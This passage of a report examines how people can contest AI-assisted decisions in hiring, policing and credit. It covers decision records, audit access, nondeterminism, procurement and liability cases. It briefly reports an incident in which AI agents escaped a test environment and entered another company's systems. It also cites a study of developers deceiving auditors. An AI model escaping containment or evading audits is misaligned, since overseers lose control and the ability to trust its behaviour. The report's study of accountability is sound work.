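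| HR manager: where does personal data go? | Answerable | Blocked |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Answerable through someone else | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: would the new facts have changed it, according to the logs? | Partly | Blocked |
| Appeals assessor: did people follow the procedure, according to the logs? | Blocked | Partly |

One obstacle was that the provider sent a minority of candidates to outsourced human scorers, and the results did not show the municipality which ones. This matters because human scorers, unlike the software, take earlier answers into account. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal by a candidate who gave two hostile answers, which scored zero, and then sixteen highly competent ones, which all scored low. One explanation would be that the hostile answers had irritated a human scorer. The appeals assessor could see that the scores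 looked odd but not whether a person had given them, although the provider's system contained that information. After the assessment, the provider had to disclose which candidates its human scorers had handled.

The old process had gaps too, because recruiters and managers chose the shortlist in meetings that left only personal notes and rough scores. Nobody could later check whether they had followed the procedure. The tool kept better records, and the municipality has since started logging informal decisions. An employer that blames a supplier for a missing answer may find that its own staff never wrote the answer down.

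These verdicts are the researchers' judgements about planned designs, not the results of real appeals. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment. The firm was paid for that work but not for the research.

### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received a mock letter from their city accusing them of illegal letting and disclosing that an AI system had helped to detect it. They then saw an information sheet on the system's purpose, data and design, and on the features that had raised their risk score. The researchers modelled the case on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024.

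Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and put things right. They also wanted to discuss it with the people in charge, get help from the organisation and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. A downloadable file would meet only some of these needs.

Other research suggests that the reader of a record will often be an adviser. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people pursue land and housing in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Applicants relied heavily on intermediaries for support. Karusala and colleagues suggest that explanations could identify the information an applicant should put into context in an appeal. The payroll employer, for example, could tell the applicant that the employment gap had affected the decision and invite them to explain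 it. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes work with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare-fraud detection system.

In the largest study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. A meaningful explanation raised the chance that people chose a system by 12.8 percentage points, and human re-review after a rejection raised it by 15.6. Having a human decide after seeing AI suggestions, rather than the AI deciding alone, raised it by 28.7 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. People did not value re-review more when wrongful rejections were more common, so they may want it for more than correcting errors.

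Nobody in this experiment contested a decision, and the features on offer did not include a decision record. The experiment supports records only indirectly, because people want a human to review the decision and that reviewer needs a record to work from. A record is also not enough unless someone is obliged to read it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts access to evidence as one requirement for contesting a decision, alongside an explanation, a forum, clear standards and effective remedies.

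### The police-report tool that kept no draft

Some products leave the deployer with no adequate record to give. Draft One, from the American police-equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement and copies the text into the report. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights organisation, reported that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If the final report wrongly describes a threat or a confession, the defendant cannot establish whether the officer or the software introduced the error.

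An Axon product manager explained that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the officer's writing with the AI's. EFF's reply is a good one because the dispute is often about which of the two wrote a sentence.

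The remaining logs recorded little more than the officer's request for a draft and signed acknowledgement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words. Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and a Colorado police department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request had to ask the company to export that data.

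California responded with a law, SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*. As summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the law requires police reports written with AI to state that AI was used and name the program, and an officer must sign to verify their accuracy. It also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage involved. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defined the first draft as the text produced solely by AI. As EFF explains, judges and defence lawyers can then compare the first draft with the final report to see which parts came from the AI and which from the officer.

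The law requires the police to keep the records, but it also affects the supplier. Before the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as Axon had designed it, could not comply. The audit trail that California requires still omits the model version and the instructions the software sent to the model, so a defendant could show that the AI wrote a false sentence but might not learn why.

### The AI Act's logs

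The AI Act also requires logs, though for other purposes. Article 12 of the 2024 text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Legislators postponed all three articles to December 2027.

Article 12 ties logging to detecting risks and monitoring the system, not to answering complaints. It specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A hiring vendor could therefore argue that its logs need not include the fields extracted from each CV. Keeping logs for six months would normally be enough for a prompt complaint, but an applicant who sues after two years may find that both companies have lawfully deleted everything. Data protection law also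 favours deletion, because it limits how long an employer may keep personal data without a reason.

### The applicant's record, field by field

The following record, with invented entries, could meet Brandes's test in the payroll case. The employer can get the fields in bold only from the vendor or the model provider.

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Application as received | CV and covering letter, 3 March, 16:12 | Employer |
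| **Extracted data** | Diploma: short course. Gap: 18 months | Vendor |
| Criteria for the job | Payroll experience and a bookkeeping qualification | Employer |
| **Hidden instructions** | The full text that the product sent with the CV, and anything the model provider added | Vendor for its own text, model provider for the rest |
| **Exact model version** | The dated release that processed this CV | Model provider |
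| **Safety filters applied** | Whether a filter blocked or altered any text | Model provider, and the vendor if it runs its own |
| **Output** | Score of 41, with any comments the model wrote | Vendor |
| Rule applied | Invite applicants who score above 60 | Employer |
| Human review | The recruiter opened only applications above 60 | Employer, checked against the vendor's log |
| Decision | Rejected on 4 March, with the name of the manager responsible | Employer |
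| What it does not establish | That the applicant is unfit for other payroll jobs | Employer |
| What it depends on | The extracted data being correct | Employer |
| **Whether anyone can repeat it** | Yes, while this model version remains available, though the score may vary | Vendor and model provider |
| How to challenge it | A named reviewer, the accepted grounds and a deadline | Employer |

With this record, the applicant could point to the diploma entry and ask for a new score. The record would also show that no recruiter had read the application, which helps determine whether the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply.

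The hidden instructions, the model version and the safety filters are easy to overlook. A vendor knows which model it requested, but the model provider may use one name for a series of releases, and then only the provider can confirm which release ran. A safety filter could remove a sentence about parental leave as sensitive personal information, leaving the model with an unexplained gap, and nobody at the employer would know. The model provider could easily send the version and a note of any filtering with each response. This information may be impossible to reconstruct a year later, so the employer has to make it a contract requirement before buying the product.

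### A perfect record of one case

Now suppose the parser had read the diploma correctly and the score was still 41. The record is complete and true, but it can neither confirm nor refute the applicant's suspicion that the product marks down foreign diplomas, because that depends on how the product would have treated someone else. The model's comments may give a reason for the score, but whether that reason is true is a separate question.

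A supporter of records could reply that the employer has many of them and, if it keeps the same fields for everyone, can compare the scores of applicants with local and foreign diplomas. The framework by Cobbe and colleagues includes this kind of check, since it covers reviews of past decisions as well as single cases. But the two groups may also differ in experience or in how they write a CV, and a small employer might see only a handful of foreign diplomas in a year. The vendor has records from many employers, but more records would not remove the other differences between applicants. The only way to isolate the diploma's effect is to rerun the same application with a different diploma, which requires access to the product.

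## The view that deployers need access to test the model

Neither general documentation nor a complete decision record can confirm or rule out the payroll applicant's suspicion about the foreign diploma. Supporters of technical access want the deployer, or someone acting for it, to be able to rerun the application with one detail changed and to test the product on the other people the employer screens.

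Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that a model that seems fair in one use may be harmful in another, depending on whom it affects and how the organisation acts on its output. They therefore want the companies closest to each use to test the model. They count any company that builds a model into an application as a deployer, which would include the payroll vendor.

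A hiring experiment found differences between models that documents would not reveal. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models assess 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Each model gave a score out of 100 and, separately, a recommendation to shortlist or reject. The cut-off score that best matched a model's recommendations was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. If a vendor switched models and an employer kept its cut-off of 60, the employer's hiring standard could therefore change unintentionally. Roy and colleagues conclude that fitness for use is a property of the whole configured system, including its instructions and screening rules, and not of the model alone.

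### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | What it allows | Which of the applicant's questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submitting applications, including altered ones, and seeing the output | Would a similar applicant have passed? Partly, why was I rejected? |
| Fixed version | Running those queries on the release that made the decision | None alone, but without it the answers may describe a different model |
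| Logs | Reading what the system received and produced, and what users did | Was AI used? Was my data right? Did a human check? |
| Internal scores | Seeing numbers behind the output, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the decision was, which is part of why |
| Weights | Running and studying the model without its provider | The same as queries, even years later, and some deeper study of why |

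By using logs and reruns together, a deployer may be able to tell whether the parser, the vendor's instructions or the model caused an error, but no kind of access can establish who is responsible.

The employer has to send the queries through the vendor's product. If it pasted the CV into the model provider's public chatbot, it would be testing a system without the vendor's parser, instructions or scoring method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise lists access to the deployed version, with all its safeguards in place, among the things that auditors of leading AI companies need.

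### Whether queries are enough

Auditors call query-only access *black-box*. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as probabilities, and *white-box* access covers everything, including the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that outside auditors of the leading models, who at the time could usually do little more than send queries, needed more access. Nobody can try every input, so auditors find mainly the failures they think to look for. With queries alone, they can't tell whether a response reflects the model or a filter placed in front of it, and a company that knows the test questions can adjust its answers to them.

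*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended queries as the minimum that any audit needs, because they produce evidence about the actual system and are easy to repeat. Much of the debate has since been about outside evaluators of the most advanced models. For example, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for these evaluators, whose problem is broader than that of an employer with one disputed rejection.

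Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps auditors. In one task, an auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's software was powerful enough, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the internals helped considerably, though detection remained far from perfect on average.

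Those two results come from small classifiers with five input features, so the figures won't apply to a language model, but the reasoning probably will. A gap between groups is a difference in the model's outputs, so an employer can measure it more precisely by collecting more outputs. If the employer trusts its vendor to return real results, it needs many queries more than it needs the model's weights. In a lawsuit, where that trust is gone, queries alone are weaker evidence.

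Outsiders can struggle to get access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and a list of seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved.

### Four hundred CVs, two names

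Suppose the employer wants to know whether the product treats people differently because of their names. The vendor submits 400 CVs twice, once with a name common among the local majority and once with a name common among an immigrant community, and changes nothing else. The result is the same in 348 pairs. In 38 pairs only the CV with the majority name passes, and in 14 pairs only the CV with the immigrant community name passes.

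If the name made no difference, the 52 pairs that changed should split about evenly, 26 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(38 − 14)² ÷ (38 + 14) = 24² ÷ 52 = 576 ÷ 52 ≈ 11.1

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 11.1 or more about one time in a thousand. This formula leaves out the unchanged pairs, but the size of the effect depends on them. Using the second name reduces passes by a net 24 in 400, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

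Pairing makes the test strong because the vendor compares each CV with itself. The vendor should still submit the CVs in random order and keep the model version fixed. If it ran every CV under one name in the morning and under the other name after an update, the update could explain the result.

### What the paired test leaves open

The test gives strong evidence that changing this name changed results in this version of the product for CVs like these. It doesn't show that the product disfavours the whole community, because the vendor tried only one name from each group. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use a better design for that question, creating paired candidates for real job postings and drawing each name at random from lists of distinctively Black and White names.

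When a test covers many names, some pairs will get different scores by chance. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with protected castes and tribes in India with other surnames, and found no significant effect overall. A later search of the results showed that one model had scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78 on the same weakened CV, but there were also gaps in the opposite direction. A rejected applicant could reasonably ask about such a gap, but a vendor or critic who reported only the most striking pair would mislead people.

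The test also does not show that any particular person lost an interview because of their name. Suppose the product rejected 190 of the 400 CVs under the second name. Of those, 38 (one in five) passed under the first name, but the 14 CVs that passed only under the second name suggest that instability caused some of those 38 differences. An applicant with such a name has good grounds to demand a fresh decision, but most people rejected under that name would have been rejected under the other name too.

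A product that picked candidates by tossing a coin would normally pass the paired test, because its decisions would change equally often in each direction. So someone also has to check that a product prefers better candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of CVs, with one clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs, but models had more trouble when the two CVs were similar, as they usually are near a cut-off.

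The vendor could also test whether a CV's presentation affects the model's output. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications. For example, they turned bullet points into paragraphs or imitated the damage software does when extracting text from a document. The result of comparing two candidates changed in roughly 29% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. The study tested small open models, so a commercial product may do better, but an employer can't know that without testing it.

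Swapping the diploma on a CV is harder than swapping the name. Raman and colleagues warn that mechanical swaps can mislead when they ignore social reality. If every job on a CV was abroad, a local diploma might change the model's output only because the combination is unusual. The diplomas may also cover different material, as when a foreign bookkeeping course leaves out local payroll tax. The vendor would need pairs of diplomas that a payroll expert considers equivalent, and a plausible career for each.

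### One application, twenty runs

The vendor runs the payroll application 20 times on the version that rejected it, without changing anything. It passes 13 times and fails 7, a pass rate of 65%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

The runs measure consistency and not merit, so they don't show that the product should have passed the applicant. But the employer can no longer treat the score of 41 as a stable measurement of the application. Whether this person got an interview depended partly on luck, and no feature of the CV explains why the run that counted was a failure. The employer could fairly send the application to a recruiter, along with any others whose results change between runs. If all 20 runs had passed, the employer would have reason to suspect that it was testing a different version from the one that made the decision.

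If an employer changes the diploma, reruns the application once and sees a pass, it has learned very little, because results vary even when nothing changes. At a pass rate of 65%, two identical submissions would give different results 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). The employer should run both versions many times. Suppose the application passed 19 times out of 20 with an equivalent local diploma and 13 times out of 20 with the foreign one. If the diploma made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result would therefore be reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that the foreign diploma hurt this applicant.

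### Why identical requests give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the choice varies. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always give the same answer.

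In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

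The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an applicant's score could depend on how many other people's requests arrived at the same moment.

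Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to run in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, software that companies use to run open models. So a vendor that runs its own model can make its scores repeatable if it accepts slower processing, while one that rents a model depends on what the provider offers.

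*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't prevent batch effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors can also change responses. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, so a small early difference can grow.

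Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities that four open models assigned to tokens. These varied noticeably between runs when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were near 0 or 1. If hiring products behave the same way, clear cases will mostly get the same result each time, and results will vary mostly for borderline applicants. Internal scores can reveal a close call from a single run, but they also fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 varied over two weeks when the prompt was always the single letter "x".

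A fixed version therefore keeps the model the same but doesn't guarantee the same answer. It is still essential because providers sometimes change or withdraw models. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes. A fingerprint can alert a vendor to a change but can't restore the earlier system. Researchers have the same difficulty. For the planning paper *Belief-State Engine* (2026), the researchers froze the model version where the provider allowed it and repeated their work on an open model to avoid depending on the provider.

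### How buyers obtain access

Most employers will get only the access that their contract gives them. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers, but that agreement exists to help the vendor comply with the Act, which may take less access than answering an applicant's complaint. The Article provides for voluntary template contract terms from the AI Office, but Punzi and colleagues report that the Office has not yet published any. A small vendor must therefore negotiate with a large model provider without official terms to cite.

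The employer's contract with the vendor needs a separate clause that lets the employer run altered test applications on the live product, repeat runs within the deadline for answering a complaint, and access the old version for as long as people can sue. The vendor can promise access to the old version only if the model provider has promised it to the vendor.

Public bodies can start from the EU model contractual clauses for AI, which Punzi and colleagues mention. A network of public buyers drafted these voluntary clauses in 2023 with the Commission's support. The 2023 version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help explain individual outcomes, including the key factors and what change to the input would have led to a different result. A supplier of a language-model product could hardly identify such a change without running altered applications through the model.

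Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making has stronger access requirements. A federal department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test every released version when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The department can also authorise outsiders to examine the software. These requirements suit software that a supplier delivers to the department, but it is less clear how a department could secure access to every past version of a language model that runs only on the provider's servers.

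The US federal government has relied more on documents and queries. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. It required agencies without access to the code, model or data to test in another way, such as by querying the service. A December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, M-26-04, told agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report problems. It was meant to check that models met the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so it did little for someone contesting a decision.

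### Refusing to use what nobody can examine

Some critics say that an organisation without adequate access should not use the system for serious decisions. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called on public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to follow, such as a short points-based scoring system. Rudin said such models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data comes in meaningful categories.

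The payroll vendor used a language model because the information in a CV doesn't come in categories. The vendor could limit the model to extracting qualifications and dates, then score them with a published formula that applicants could check. This would make the decision much easier to contest, but the extraction would still need testing. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs and asked models to label each as present or absent, the share of removals that models detected ranged from 26% to 87%.

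The usual reply is that refusal has drawbacks too. The employer would probably go back to recruiters who skim hundreds of CVs, and nobody can test a recruiter by changing the name on a CV and having them read it again with no memory of the first reading. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than in human decisions, provided that the law requires records and allows examination. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Strict access rules might also favour large vendors, which can afford to keep old versions running and employ people to test them.

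These are good arguments against requiring everyone to understand a model before using it, but not against testing it, because Kleinberg's point depends on access and the drugs in London's argument have been through trials. The tests described here are also small. The paired test takes 800 runs and the repeat test 20, which a vendor with many customers would barely notice. Keeping old versions available costs more, and the model provider bears most of that expense.

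How much an employer would lose by refusing to use models it cannot examine depends on what "examine" means. If it means having the weights, the rule would exclude most leading commercial models, and the weights would add little to what the employer could learn about unequal treatment from a large number of queries. If it means being able to query the version that made a decision for as long as people can challenge that decision, many vendors could comply. M-25-21 already imposes a rule of this type on agencies, which must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices, including testing, unless they obtain a waiver. If a vendor refuses even to run altered applications, the employer has no good way to tell a rejected candidate whether the diploma mattered, and should not let that product decide who gets an interview.

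## The view that model providers should answer and pay for harm

Supporters of provider liability want whoever controls the model to answer to the people it harms and to compensate them. They regard giving deployers more information as second best, because deployers can't change the model however much they know about it. Giving deployers access to test the model also shifts the work of testing to them. A provider that sells to thousands of businesses can leave each one to find the same fault separately, and to pay for the harm if it misses the fault.

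In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe systems in which several companies, linked by flows of data, jointly produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. Each company can see little beyond its own suppliers and customers, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A few large providers own the models and cloud services that the others depend on and set the terms of supply, which can push responsibility onto customers with no power over the model. This supports looking to providers when harm occurs, but Cobbe, Veale and Singh also warn that responsibility in such chains is hard to assign to any one company.

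David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found a similar problem inside the companies. Many of the 27 AI engineers they interviewed for a study published the same year saw ethical problems as the responsibility of someone earlier or later in the chain.

The economic argument goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose that a model's misreading of foreign diplomas costs applicants €2 million in lost earnings, spread evenly across 400 employers. Each employer owes €5,000. If thorough testing costs €20,000 per employer, paying the claims is cheaper than looking for the fault. The model provider could find and correct the fault for €200,000, but has little financial reason to do so if only employers pay.

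By the same argument, the provider shouldn't pay when the fault lies elsewhere. If the vendor instructed the model to ignore any qualification it didn't recognise, the provider may have no way to notice, while the vendor could fix the instruction in a minute. The argument therefore supports making providers pay for faults in their models, but not for every bad decision involving one, so somebody still has to find out which company caused the harm.

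### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data and her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

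In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The Court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender generally would not have the information. It therefore placed the duty to explain on the company that produced the score and had that information. The Court left the dispute to the administrative court in Wiesbaden that had referred the question. A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addressed how much a scorer must reveal.

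The judgment may not apply to the payroll vendor. SCHUFA is a controller because it collects data for its own scoring business. A vendor that scores only the CVs an employer sends, on that employer's instructions, will usually call itself a *processor*, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Articles 15 and 22 put their main duties on controllers. The vendor's claim to be a processor is weaker if it chose the scoring method itself or uses the CVs to improve its product. The judgment is even less likely to apply to the model provider, which returns whatever number the vendor's instructions ask for and may not know that the number is a hiring score.

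### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than any of the employers.

American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be an agent if the plaintiff's allegations were true. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional hiring work, and that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin added that the maker of a spreadsheet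 program would not be an agent just because an employer used it to filter out all applicants over forty. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

Workday's best legal argument is that employers don't control it. An agent normally acts under the control of the party that appointed it, and an employer can't inspect or direct Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough even if the employer never uses it, and that employers can switch features off, override results or cancel the contract. Customers of almost any software can do these things, so the harder requirement in Chang's test is that the employer has delegated enough of the decision. Under that test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people on its own or if recruiters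 almost never override its recommendations. Applicants don't have the decision records they would need to prove how often recruiters override the software.

The case has continued despite changes in federal policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, and in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang argues that neither change undermines the agency theory, because Lin relied on the wording of the statute and the ordinary law of agency. California later put a similar idea into its employment regulations, which since October 2025 have defined an agent to include anyone who carries out a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

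On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not an employer is liable. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough of a connection to California even for applicants who live elsewhere. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of race discrimination and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either.

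The parties now dispute who may sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday said it was a vendor and had made none of the disputed decisions. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

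### Reports that applicants never saw

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik took a different legal approach in suing Eightfold AI, whose software evaluates candidates for large employers such as Microsoft. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. It argues that the results are *consumer reports* under the act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit agencies.

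That law is well suited to challenging a decision. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The person can then demand their file from the agency that compiled it and dispute mistakes, which the agency must normally investigate within thirty days. AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc* points out that the plaintiffs don't have to prove bias, only that Eightfold compiled such reports without following the procedures. A payroll applicant with the same rights could see that the parser had recorded the diploma as a short course and make the vendor correct it.

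The plaintiffs filed the case in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it under a federal case number. In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, analyses information that applicants provided, and is not a reporting agency.

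Much may depend on where the data came from. The complaint alleges that Eightfold added material from social media profiles, location data and online tracking. If it did, it looks more like a credit agency than a vendor that scores only the CV it receives, and a win for the plaintiffs might not help the payroll applicant. The plaintiffs also say the product filtered out low-ranked candidates before any human looked at them, while Chang describes it as only making recommendations to recruiters.

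### The airline that answered for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the deployer, Air Canada, had to pay for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt, booking flights after a grandmother's death, read in a chatbot answer on the airline's website that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website correctly stated that they could not. Air Canada refused the refund, then argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

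British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how little a claimant may need to know. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and never had to find out who built the chatbot or why it was wrong. If the supplier had been the only possible defendant, a claim this small would hardly have been worth bringing.

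| Case | Defendant | What the defendant supplied | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* | SCHUFA | A finished credit score | EU ruling in December 2023, with the dispute sent back to the German court |
| *Mobley* | Workday | Finished hiring software | Hearing on group claims on 9 March 2027 |
| *Kistler* | Eightfold AI | Finished hiring software | Motion to dismiss filed in April 2026 |
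| *Moffatt* | Air Canada | Its own customer service, through a chatbot | Customer won in February 2024 |
| *Walters* | OpenAI | A general-purpose assistant, directly to its user | OpenAI won in May 2025 |

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the only one of these cases against the maker of a general-purpose model. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced false accusations against the radio host Mark Walters, who sued for defamation. The journalist recognised within about ninety minutes that the accusations were false. In Chang's view, the user still decided what to do with the output, so OpenAI was not liable.

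Chang also excludes companies that release a model's weights for others to run, because they have no contract with the employer and don't act on anyone's behalf. Neither example covers the payroll case, where the provider runs the model itself under contract to a vendor, and the model produces the score. An applicant could argue that the vendor had passed part of the employer's job on to the provider. The provider could reply that it is like the maker of the spreadsheet, because it processes whatever instructions it receives. None of these five cases settles whether the applicant or the provider is right.

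### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 is the law that comes closest to holding model providers liable for harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Software counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The Directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

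Suppose a clinic buys software that sorts referrals by urgency. The language model inside it leaves out a line about chest pain, and the patient has a heart attack while waiting. The patient can sue the company that made the software without proving that it was careless. If the model was defective and made the software defective, the patient can also sue the model provider as the maker of a component. Where both are liable, each owes the patient the full amount, and they decide between themselves how much each pays.

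The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The Directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
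- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect was the cause.
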